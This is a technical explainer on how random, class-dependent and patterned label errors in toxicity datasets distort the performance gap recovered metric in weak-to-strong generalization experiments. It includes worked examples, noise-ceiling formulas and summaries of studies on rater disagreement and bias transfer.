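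Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that label errors increase. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Dividing 0.009 by the gap of about 0.21 between the supervisor and the ceiling gives the second spread, so the calculation seems to ignore uncertainty in the supervisor and ceiling accuracies. If the ± describes repeated training runs, label errors wouldn't widen the PGR's spread, because they shrink the differences between runs by the same factor as the gap. They would increase only the uncertainty from the limited number of test items.

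Random errors can also bias PGR if the experimenter uses the test labels to choose among models. The best of twenty checkpoints scores well partly because some of its predictions match the labels by chance, and a noisier test set makes this effect larger relative to the gap. Burns and colleagues note that their best test accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason. The formula holds for models that the experimenter chose before seeing the scores.

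### When errors depend on the class

Raters may miss insults more often than they see insults where there are none. The errors are still random within each class, but PGR in plain accuracy is no longer safe. Suppose half the comments are truly toxic and the models are right this often:

| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Strong student | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
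| Strong ceiling | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The student has recovered a quarter of the gap on toxic comments and three quarters on harmless ones, for a PGR of 0.5 overall. If raters label 30% of the toxic comments "not toxic" and make no other mistakes, 15% of all labels are wrong, as before. The measured gap on toxic comments shrinks to 40% of its true size, while the gap on harmless comments doesn't change. PGR rises to 0.61 because the harmless comments, where the student did better, now make up most of the measured gap. If the raters made their errors on the harmless comments instead, PGR would be 0.39.

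Changing the metric solves this. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two classes. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that it obeys a straight-line formula whatever the two error rates are:

measured = (1 − α − β) × true + (α + β)/2

Here α is the share of comments labeled "toxic" that are really harmless, and β is the share of comments labeled "not toxic" that are really toxic. The same formula applies to AUC. Because the formula is linear, it preserves the ratio of two gaps, so errors that differ by class do not change PGR in balanced accuracy or AUC. In the example, α is 0 and β is 0.23, the balanced accuracies are 0.654, 0.700 and 0.746, and PGR is again 0.5.

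An experimenter who balances the two classes by their labels gets this protection without changing the metric, since plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy when the classes are the same size. Burns and colleagues kept their classes roughly balanced, and EleutherAI used AUC, so class-dependent errors should have had little effect on either set of PGRs.

Random label errors can change PGR in other metrics. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error, up to scaling, is the only weighted sum of the two classes' error rates that always follows such a line. F1, a popular score in toxicity work, combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags. In the example, PGR in F1 is 0.43 with correct labels and 0.47 with the raters' errors. Even with correct labels it isn't 0.5, which shows that PGRs in different metrics aren't comparable.

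By the same formula, random errors shrink AUC gaps much more when toxic comments are rare. If 8% of comments are toxic and raters mislabel 5% of both classes, 38% of the comments labeled "toxic" are harmless. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.75. Gaps in AUC shrink to 62% of their true size, while gaps in accuracy shrink only to 90%. PGR computed from AUC is still right on average, but much less precise than the 5% error rate would suggest.

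### When errors depend on the comment

No metric gives the same guarantee if some comments are more likely than others to get a wrong label, as contested comments always are. Let p be the share of the rater pool that would give the majority answer to a comment, and count a model as correct if it gives that answer. A single randomly chosen rater then disagrees with the majority with probability 1 − p, so by the same arithmetic as before, a gap between two models on that comment has weight 2p − 1. The weight is 0.9 for a comment that 95% of the pool would label the same way, 0.2 for one that splits the pool 60 to 40, and 0 for an even split.

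Scoring against single votes therefore amounts to scoring on a test set made up mostly of uncontested comments. Suppose half the comments are uncontested, with p = 0.95, and half are contested, with p = 0.6, and the strong ceiling beats the supervisor by 12 points on each half. If the student gains 9 points on the uncontested comments and 3 on the contested ones, its true PGR is 0.5 and its measured PGR is 0.66. If the two gains are swapped, the true PGR is still 0.5 but the measured PGR is 0.34.

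A low score of the second kind would mislead a safety team that cares about the contested comments. But the measured PGR can't fall far below the true one unless the student recovered less on the clear comments. A user can check this by computing PGR separately for comments with lopsided votes and comments with close ones.

Comments sorted by one group of raters' votes should be scored with labels from a different group. Three out of three raters can agree on a comment by chance, which makes it look clear even if the wider pool is evenly split.

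*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under a broad range of error rates that vary by item, ranking items by their probability of being labeled toxic gives the same order under the noisy labels as under the correct ones. The model that ranks items best on the noisy labels is therefore also the best on the correct ones. This does not guarantee that PGR stays the same, because PGR depends on the differences in performance among three imperfect models, and label errors can change those differences by different factors.

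### The noise ceiling

Even a model that knew the rater pool perfectly would lose points on contested comments. Its best strategy against a single random vote is to give the answer that most of the pool would give, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), where p can now be the share of the pool that would say "toxic". The average over the test set is the noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

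For the dataset with half its comments at 0.95 and half at 0.6, the ceiling is 0.775 when each label is a single vote. If the label is the majority of three votes instead, the perfect predictor is right on 99% of the clear comments and 65% of the contested ones, which raises the ceiling to about 0.82. The ceiling therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the dataset. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, strictly separates single votes, majority votes and vote shares for this reason.

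Dividing all three models' scores by the noise ceiling doesn't change PGR, because the factor cancels again. The noise ceiling does help explain a narrow gap. If the supervisor scores 0.73 and the strong ceiling 0.76 on single votes from this dataset, the strong ceiling is 1.5 points below the best possible score. A bigger model or more training could barely widen the gap, and PGR will be erratic however well the student learned.

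Agreement between two raters is too strict a limit for a model, though people often use it as one. Two random raters agree on a comment with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 71% in the example, while a perfect predictor agrees with one rater 77.5% of the time because it makes no slips and holds no minority opinions. So a strong ceiling that agrees with raters more than they agree with each other isn't suspicious.

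*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows the same for graded scores. If a label is the average of several ratings, the highest correlation that any model can reach with it is the square root of the label's reliability. In simulations with very noisy raters, agreement between two raters was only 0.48, but a model that predicted the true scores exactly reached 0.80. The square-root formula estimated this limit as 0.81 from two ratings per essay.

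The rule also applies to toxicity vote shares, using reliabilities from the Spearman–Brown formula. A reliability of 0.89 for ten Wikipedia raters allows a correlation of up to 0.94, and a reliability of 0.39 for four Civil Comments raters allows up to 0.62. A model whose predictions correlated at 0.6 with the original Civil Comments vote shares could therefore be close to perfect.

AUC has its own noise ceiling, which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, express through pairs of comments. If p and p′ are the toxic shares of two randomly chosen comments and θ is the toxic share overall,

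best AUC = 1 − E[min(p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p))] / (2θ(1 − θ))

The expression inside the average is the chance that the pair gets labels in the less likely order. If half of each group in the example dataset leans toward "toxic" and half toward "not toxic", the toxic shares are 0.95, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.05. The best AUC against single votes is then 0.86, although the best accuracy is still 0.775. When toxic comments are rare, the accuracy ceiling is not very informative, because a model that never flags anything already scores above 90%.

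### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

The formulas require the true share of the pool, but a dataset has only a few votes per comment. Using the observed vote shares instead overestimates the ceiling. If the pool is evenly split on a comment, three raters will still divide 3–0 or 2–1, so their majority share averages 0.75 instead of 0.5. For the example dataset, the plug-in estimate is 0.86 with three raters and 0.80 with ten, while the true value is 0.775. A user who trusted the three-rater estimate would think a strong ceiling of 0.76 could still rise by ten points.

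Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, worked out how fast this bias shrinks. On comments with a clear majority, it falls in inverse proportion to the number of raters. Near an even split, where contested toxicity labels lie, it falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. For an image dataset with about 50 labels per picture, they showed that the bias is below 0.3 percentage points, but those pictures were hardly ambiguous.

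Replacing the votes with a classifier's probabilities does not solve the problem, even if the probabilities are well calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic. A classifier that gives every comment in a balanced dataset a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the formula would return a noise ceiling of 0.5.

Estimating the ceiling from another crowd's votes causes a different problem. Ushio and colleagues used a later crowd's labels to estimate the lowest possible error for a set of small images, but an existing model already had a lower error than their estimate. The later crowd had labeled shrunken images, while the original labels came from searches for the full-size pictures. Similarly, if new raters label Civil Comments under new instructions, their votes give a ceiling for their own labels, not the original ones.

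If the new votes at least put the comments in the right order, the distorted vote shares can be corrected. In both works, Ushio and colleagues sort the items by vote share and fit the never-decreasing curve that comes closest to the original yes-or-no labels. The height of the curve estimates the true share. In a simulation with 10,000 items, estimates from distorted shares were close to the right answer with this correction and far from it without. Having few votes per item still leaves an error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes per item.

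The 2026 work also gives a way to test an estimator on real data, where the true value is unknown. If a share ν of the labels is replaced with random ones that have the same proportion of "toxic", the lowest possible balanced error t must become (1 − ν)t + ν/2. This is the straight line from earlier, applied to the best possible model. If an estimator's results leave the range that the line allows as ν increases, the estimator can't be trusted at ν = 0 either.

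Inoshita compared several estimators on the same data, and their results differed enough to reverse the conclusion. For a classifier of emotions in text, the estimated share of error that was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier beat the best possible predictor, which Inoshita rightly treats as a sign of a bad estimate. With only about three raters per text, it was impossible to fully separate rater mistakes from real ambiguity.

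For offensiveness, with five raters on each of about 10,750 texts, a standard classifier was wrong 33% of the time. The conservative estimate of the unavoidable error is 14%, and an estimate that corrects for the small number of raters is 21%. The noise ceiling is therefore about 0.79 to 0.86. A strong ceiling that scored 0.79 on these labels might be at that limit or up to seven points below it, and telling which would require more votes per text.

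## What errors that follow a pattern do to the recovered gap

Random label errors cancel in PGR, but errors that follow a pattern don't, because a model can learn them and score higher by repeating them. The strong ceiling has the best chance of doing this because it trains on the raters' own labels and is then scored against labels from the same raters. If those raters tend to mark harmless comments about gay people as toxic, the ceiling can learn the same mistake and gain a point each time it repeats it on the test set.

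The student learns the raters' habitual mistakes only through the weak supervisor, whose predictions repeat some of them, leave out others and add new ones. When the student correctly judges a comment that the raters mislabeled, it loses a point that the ceiling gains by repeating their mistake, which makes PGR too low. PGR can also be too high if the student copies the raters' mistakes very closely.

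### A worked example

Suppose that, by whichever standard the evaluator has chosen, 90% of the test comments have sound labels and 10% have labels with a patterned error. The first two columns of the table are invented figures for how often each model is right on the soundly labeled comments and how often it matches the faulty label on the others. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

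| | Accuracy on sound items | Faulty labels matched | Measured accuracy | Accuracy on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.735 | 0.715 |
| Strong student | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.796 | 0.816 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.830 |

The student's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.796. In a yes-or-no task, a model that doesn't match a faulty label has given the right answer, so against corrected labels the student scores 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.816. The two PGRs are

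measured PGR = (0.796 − 0.735) / (0.890 − 0.735) = 0.39

corrected PGR = (0.816 − 0.715) / (0.830 − 0.715) = 0.88

The measured figure makes the student look far behind the ceiling, but on corrected labels it trails by only 1.4 points. A larger test set would narrow the interval around 0.39 but wouldn't correct the error. Balanced accuracy or AUC wouldn't correct it in general either, because those metrics protect against label errors only when the errors are random within each class.

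If the student matches the faulty labels 85% of the time, its measured accuracy rises to 0.841 and its measured PGR to 0.68, but against corrected labels its accuracy falls to 0.771 and its PGR to 0.49. An evaluator who compared the two students by measured PGR would pick the worse one.

A formula shows when the two PGRs come apart. Let q be the share of faulty labels. Let Gs and Gc be the leads of the student and the ceiling over the supervisor on sound items, and let Fs and Fc be their leads in matching faulty labels. Then

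measured PGR = ((1 − q)Gs + qFs) / ((1 − q)Gc + qFc)

corrected PGR = ((1 − q)Gs − qFs) / ((1 − q)Gc − qFc)

The measured and true PGR agree if the student recovers the same share of the ceiling's lead on the faulty items as on the sound ones. In the example, the student recovers 0.09 / 0.15 = 60% of the lead on sound items, and the ceiling's lead in matching faulty labels is 20 points. A student that matched 72% of the faulty labels would recover 60% of that lead too, so both PGRs would be 0.6. The measured PGR is too low if the student matches fewer than 72% of the faulty labels and too high if it matches more.

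Random errors always meet this condition. The two PGRs also agree if all three models match the faulty labels equally often, because Fs and Fc are then zero. So raters' mistakes distort PGR only if the three models learn them to different degrees.

The distortion grows quickly with the share of faulty labels. The next table keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Faulty labels | Student matches 40%: measured | Student matches 40%: corrected | Student matches 85%: measured | Student matches 85%: corrected |
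|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

With 20% faulty labels and a student that mostly doesn't learn the errors, the measured PGR is 0.20, about what several safety experiments reported, even though the student is actually more accurate than the strong ceiling. This result requires many patterned errors, all of a kind that the ceiling learns much better than the student does.

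Whether a real student ends up nearer 40% or 85% depends on how it learns. Suppose the supervisor calls 60% of harmless comments about gay people toxic, and nothing in the text separates those comments from the other 40%. A student that fits the thresholded labels as closely as possible will answer "toxic" every time, because that matches the supervisor 60% of the time, and so it will amplify the supervisor's mistake. A student that relies more on its pretraining, which included many harmless mentions of gay people, may call far fewer than 60% of them toxic.

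### Which mistakes large models learn

The example assumes that a large model trained on raters' labels learns their mistakes better than a small one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found evidence for this in image classification. They used an algorithm to flag items in the test sets of ten popular datasets when the label disagreed with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, including 2.9% for a set of film reviews and 3.9% for a set of Amazon product reviews.

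"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" ranked 34 existing models on mislabeled images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using only the images that had a clear correct label. NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last place to first. None of the models had trained on these images, so the large ones had not memorized the wrong labels. They had learned regularities that also predicted the mistakes, and a strong ceiling model can do the same.

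The selection method probably exaggerates the reversal. Northcutt and colleagues used the predictions of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, to flag the ImageNet errors. An image was therefore more likely to enter the set if a ResNet had given the right answer, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to 2nd. They also couldn't tell whether the large models had learned the errors from the training labels or whether years of tuning against the same test labels had favored designs that reproduce them.

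Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of the models on the whole ImageNet test set, since only 2.9% of the images had a clear error of this kind. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 at an estimated share of 9%. PGR is more fragile than a ranking. In the worked example, with 5% of the labels faulty, the measured PGR is 0.50 and the corrected PGR is 0.72, although the order of the three models stays the same.

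Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to imitate those errors and were trained to do so. This suggests that the measured PGR is too low, because the ceiling learns the raters' mistakes directly from their labels, while the student discards some of the mistakes that reach it through the supervisor.

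This may not hold for toxicity. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for a model to imitate than a small model's errors, because models learn about human behavior in pretraining. Treating every swear word as an insult is a familiar human habit, and a student might need only a few hints from its supervisor to adopt it in full. The student would then be closer to the 85% case.

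### Errors in the weak labels

The supervisor's errors affect the student even if every reference label is correct. To study this, Burns and colleagues made artificial weak labels that varied the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same.

Their first experiment trained very simple classifiers on a dataset of science questions. A model from the GPT-4 family turned each question into a list of numerical features, and each classifier learned how much weight to give them. The supervisors could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student nearly did so. It was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

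Then they flipped some of the correct labels at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these was far more accurate than its labels, because it couldn't learn the flips and they largely averaged out. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor's labels had been before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the ones it could learn.

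In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues applied the same idea to language datasets and full finetuning. They made six sets of weak labels for each dataset, all with the error rate of a real small model.

| Weak labels | Where the errors are |
|---|---|
| Real supervisor | Wherever the small model is wrong |
| Random | Anywhere |
| Longest prompt | On the longest texts |
| Shortest prompt | On the shortest texts |
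| Ceiling unconfident | Where the strong ceiling is least sure |
| Ceiling confidently correct | Where the strong ceiling is right and most sure |

PGR varied widely across the six sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. The results are plotted without exact values. Students trained on a real supervisor's labels often improved for a while and then began to pick up its errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students picked them up much sooner. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. In toxicity data, the nearest equivalent to the "longest prompt" labels would be those from a supervisor that errs on every comment containing a particular word.

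The third experiment made imitation as easy as possible. Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt and asked what the student thought, so the student could match its training labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell to 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

They also tried this with their best method for language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss. It adds a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. On the original tasks it raised PGR to about 0.8, but with the verdict in the prompt, PGR was only 0.046 ± 0.108.

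Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why supervisor accuracy predicts so little. They study students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

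They also prove that an experimenter can't tell from unlabeled data which situation they are in. They construct two cases with the same texts, the same weak labels and the same student predictions. In one, the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower. An experimenter needs correct labels to distinguish the two, though the number needed doesn't depend on how many features the student has. Finetuning a whole language model isn't linear, so the proofs don't directly apply to it, but the conclusion fits what Burns and colleagues observed.

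Predictable errors can do more or less harm than random ones, depending on the data. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared students trained on weak labels from a model called BiomedCLIP with students trained on labels that had random errors at the same rate. Students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower in AUC on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on photographs of skin lesions, but 0.03 to 0.04 higher on chest X-rays.

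The X-ray task had 15 separate findings, but BiomedCLIP mostly distinguished normal images from abnormal ones. Many of its labels were therefore wrong, though even the wrong ones carried information because several findings often occur in the same patient. A supervisor that calls every angry comment toxic might similarly teach a student something useful about toxicity. The students in these experiments were image classifiers smaller than the model that labeled their data, so the effects may differ in size in a weak-to-strong experiment.

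### When noisy training labels lower the strong ceiling

Errors in the training labels can also raise PGR by making the strong ceiling worse. If the raters made random mistakes throughout the dataset, the ceiling could average them out given unlimited data, as the student did with the random flips. It can't do so completely with a few thousand comments, and a large model that passes through the data several times may memorize some of the wrong labels.

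Slips affect the student less than the ceiling, because the supervisor labels comments that it didn't train on. A slip on one of those comments can't be predicted from the text, so the supervisor's label doesn't reproduce it. The ceiling therefore trains on slips that are absent from the student's labels. Slips in the other half of the dataset can still affect the student indirectly, because the supervisor trained on them and may be less accurate as a result.

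Suppose the true accuracies with clean training labels are, as at the beginning, 0.70 for the supervisor, 0.76 for the student and 0.82 for the ceiling. If noisy training labels lower only the ceiling, to 0.79, PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.06 / 0.09 = 0.67, even though the student has learned nothing more. If the noise lowers all three accuracies by three points, PGR stays at 0.5. Random errors in the training labels are therefore a poor explanation for a low PGR, unless they lower the student's accuracy more than the ceiling's.

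In extreme cases the student outperforms the ceiling, as in the math experiments by Shi and colleagues, where PGR reached 1.27. Bad labels in the ceiling's training data could explain such a result, but so could a better choice of training examples for the student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined this on chess puzzles, which come with difficulty ratings. With a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, their trust filter had mostly kept easy puzzles. When they matched the difficulty of the training puzzles without using the filter, the smaller students still got part of the filter's benefit. Easier examples therefore explain some of the benefit, and cleaner labels may explain some of the rest.

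In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), students trained on preference data with a method called ANCHOR beat their ceiling, the strong model trained on gold labels, by 0.11 points on average, which is too little to mean much. When tested on a different preference dataset, they were 5.45 points behind a strong model trained on that dataset's own labels.

Much of this second gap remained when the strong model trained on gold labels from the first dataset, so weak supervision can't have caused all of it. Part of a strong ceiling's lead comes from familiarity with one particular dataset, which may include its topics and its raters' typical errors. A student learns about those errors only through its supervisor.

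### Bias that passes from model to model

Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, tested how bias against identity groups passes through model-made labels in Civil Comments. They trained nine copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, on human labels for about 220,000 comments, then averaged the copies' predictions to label other comments. The resulting training set had 878,620 comments with model-made labels and 46,232 with the original human labels.

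They trained new BERT classifiers on this data in several ways. One classifier used only the human labels, another used all the labels without distinguishing the two kinds, and others took account of where each label came from. Every classifier except the first then had a second round of training on the human labels alone. They scored all the classifiers against human labels.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
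| Human labels only (5% of the data) | 0.942–0.943 |
| All labels, treated alike | 0.942–0.943 |
| All labels, with a separate output for each kind | 0.947 |
| Any of the mixed methods, then human labels again | 0.949 |

The bias hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues measured it by pairing non-toxic comments that mention an identity group with ones that don't, and checking which comment in each pair the classifier scored as more toxic. An unbiased classifier would score each kind higher half the time. Averaged over 13 groups, their classifiers all scored the comment that mentions the group higher between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. The classifier trained only on human labels was the least biased, but only slightly.

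In the worked example's terms, this suggests that Fs and Fc are small. If the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all overrate the toxicity of identity mentions to the same degree, they will match the raters' mistakes about equally often, and those mistakes will distort PGR very little. This is evidence against blaming a low PGR on identity bias without checking. But it comes from a single model size and only from comments that the raters had labeled non-toxic. A much larger student might resist the bias better than BERT did.

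The study also has no strong ceiling, because no classifier was trained on human labels for all the comments. The human labels are "clean" only in the sense that they were less biased than the model-made ones. So the study can't show what a classifier would learn from corrected labels.

The amount of noise mattered more than Nanda and colleagues expected. When the model-made labels were 95% accurate, a second round of training on human labels improved AUC by 0.6 points over treating all labels alike. When they repeated the experiment with labels that were 95.5% accurate, the improvement was only 0.1 points. Two toxicity experiments with supervisors of nearly the same accuracy could therefore reach different conclusions about which training method works best.

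A supervisor can also pass on a bias that didn't come from wrong labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies features that correlate with the right answer in the training data without determining it. In the Waterbirds photographs, for instance, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model may learn to rely on the background. The exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, make up 5% of the original training set. In toxicity data, harmless comments that mention gay people are similar exceptions if most of the training comments with the word "gay" are insults.

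Liu and colleagues separately varied the share of exceptions in the supervisor's labeled data and in the data the supervisor labels for the student. For a simplified regression problem, their theory predicts that the student beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and the student has enough data. The student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares.

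Suppose the exceptions are 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test set. If the two models represent the exceptions in unrelated ways, the supervisor's extra error from the correlation is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 and the student's to (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09. The student is less affected by noise in the supervisor's labels, but if the exceptions differ enough from the other items, its nine times larger error from the correlation outweighs that advantage, and adding more weak labels doesn't help.

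They tested the prediction on four image datasets with ten pairs of models each, training only the final layer. When the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data, giving the student a balanced set reduced its gain in average accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, raising the share of exceptions in the student's data toward the supervisor's share increased the gain in 36 of 40.

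Adding harmless comments that mention identity groups to the student's training texts, as Dixon and colleagues did for an ordinary classifier, could lower recovery if the supervisor still has the old bias and mislabels them. The standard design avoids this mismatch between the supervisor's and the student's training data by splitting one dataset at random, but filtering or rebalancing only one half brings it back.

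Liu and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the exceptions. They retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a training objective with a smaller penalty for confidently disagreeing with a weak label. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, by 4% to 12% on average depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21%. In the theory, however, a small average gain can accompany equal accuracy on both groups, even when the supervisor is biased, if the weakly labeled examples are balanced and the models are sufficiently dissimilar, so a student with a low PGR can be the fairer one.

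Recovering accuracy and recovering fairness are separate things, and Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, measured both. Their fairness task has nothing to do with toxicity. The models predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the measure of unfairness was the demographic parity difference:

difference = P(predicts high income | one sex) − P(predicts high income | the other sex)

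A value of 0 means the model predicts a high income equally often for men and women. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three ways of training a Pythia supervisor with 14 million parameters and a Pythia student with 410 million. The fairness penalty in the table is an extra term in the training objective that discourages predictions from varying with sex.

| Fairness penalty applied to | Student fairer than its supervisor? |
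|---|---|
| Neither model | No, about equally unfair |
| Supervisor only | No, though both were fairer than before |
| Supervisor and student | Yes |

A student didn't become fairer than its supervisor just by being larger. When only the supervisor was trained with a fairness penalty, the student inherited some of the improvement. When both models were trained with the penalty, the student was significantly fairer than its supervisor, and adding the confidence loss made it fairer still. The penalties reduced unfairness by up to 60% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5%.

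The demographic parity difference needs no reference labels, so raters' mistakes in the test set can't distort it. For toxicity, it would compare how often a model flags comments that mention gay people with how often it flags other comments. But this metric would count every difference as unfair, even one that reflects real abuse, so a model could reach a difference of zero by ignoring some of that abuse.

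## Re-scoring against individual raters and repaired labels

PGR depends only on the three models' test predictions and the reference labels. An experimenter who saved the predictions can therefore swap in different labels and recompute PGR in minutes, without retraining. The table lists where replacement labels can come from.

| New reference | What it needs | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater's vote | Individual votes or vote counts | How much each comment counts |
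| Every rater's stable opinion | Votes with rater numbers, and either repeated questions or much overlap between raters | How much each comment counts, with fewer slips |
| One group's votes | Votes and information about the raters | Which answer counts as right |
| A simulated jury | The same, plus a model trained to imitate the raters | Which answer counts as right, subject to the model's mistakes |
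| Repaired labels | People or models who review the old labels | Which answer counts as right on the reviewed comments |

None of these methods changes the labels that trained the supervisor and the ceiling. A ceiling that learned the raters' mistakes still makes them, but the ones that the new labels correct are no longer scored as right answers.

### Separating slips from stable opinions

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, try to explain why toxicity classifiers score well in tests but still annoy many users. A test usually compares the classifier with the majority label, whereas each user compares it with their own opinion. The researchers therefore score a classifier against each rater separately, after removing an estimate of the raters' accidental errors.

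They call the answer that a rater would give most often, if they judged the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers, the rater's primary label. The flip probability f is the chance that a single vote differs from it. Some raters in Civil Comments judged the same comment more than once, which produced 100,696 repeated answers. If a rater flips independently each time, two answers to the same question differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), and therefore

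f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Hardly any comments have enough repeat ratings to estimate a flip probability for each one, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments with similar vote splits into 20 bands. In the band where 55% to 60% of raters voted "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip probability of 0.176.

The next step corrects the vote shares. If a share p of the raters voted "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

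p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

with negative results set to zero. For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, p* is 0.424 / 0.648 = 0.65, so the majority becomes slightly larger. If only one rater in ten voted "toxic" and f is 0.12, p* is zero, and the method treats the dissenting vote as a slip. Finally, they draw about ten labels for each comment in these proportions and score the model's one answer against all of them.

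Many datasets have no repeated questions. For these, Gordon and colleagues arrange the votes in a matrix of raters and comments and apply singular value decomposition, a technique that film recommenders use to predict a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. They use the share of votes it fails to predict as the flip probability. With this method, a sincere opinion that few others share looks like a slip. The estimate also depends on which votes they check. On Civil Comments it was 0.163 for votes that the decomposition had already fitted and 0.222 for votes it had not seen, compared with 0.122 from repeated questions. They use 0.163 because it is closer to the estimate from repeated questions.

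They then scored an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer and would get every answer right in an ordinary test. Most people agree on the answers to the two control tasks, which are choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence and naming the object in a small picture.

| Task and metric | Source of the flip probability | Oracle against raw votes | Oracle against primary labels |
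|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, AUC | Repeated questions | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Toxicity, AUC | Matrix decomposition | 0.697 | 0.806 |
| Credibility of news articles, accuracy | Matrix decomposition | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages, accuracy | Repeated questions | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Adult content on web pages, accuracy | Matrix decomposition | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| Control: word meaning, accuracy | Matrix decomposition | 98.7% | 99.7% |
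| Control: pictures, accuracy | Matrix decomposition | 90.1% | 91.1% |

An oracle that gets every aggregated toxicity label right has an AUC of only 0.73 against individual opinions, although published classifiers reach about 0.95 against majority labels. A classifier that Gordon and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against individual opinions.

A predictor that ranked comments by how many people object to them could score above 0.73, so that figure is not the noise ceiling for AUC. This oracle only answers yes or no, and the AUC of such a predictor is the average of its accuracy on the two classes. It matched 49% of the "toxic" opinions, since the rest belong to people whom the majority outvoted, and the published figures imply that it matched about 97% of the "not toxic" ones. The choice of estimator also matters a lot, since the matrix method gives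 0.81 for the same votes.

Gordon and colleagues tested the correction on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times. They took each rater's most frequent answer as the true primary label, then applied the method to one randomly chosen answer per rater. The oracle's accuracy moved 27% of the way from the uncorrected figure toward the true one, and its AUC moved 36% of the way. Most of the distortion from slips therefore remains after the correction. The method also cannot remove mistakes that raters make consistently. If a rater marks every comment containing a swear word as toxic each time, "toxic" becomes that rater's primary label for those comments.

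### What individual votes do to PGR

As the section on random label errors showed, a gap between two models on a comment has weight |2p − 1| when the label is one rater's vote. Here p is the share of raters who voted "toxic". Under majority labels every comment has weight 1. PGR against a randomly chosen rater is therefore

PGR = Σ |2p − 1| (student − weak) / Σ |2p − 1| (ceiling − weak)

where the sums run over the test comments and each model's name stands for 1 if it gave the majority answer and 0 if it didn't. No comment's weight can be negative, so the majority answer never becomes the wrong one. Scoring against individual raters from the same pool only makes close votes count for less.

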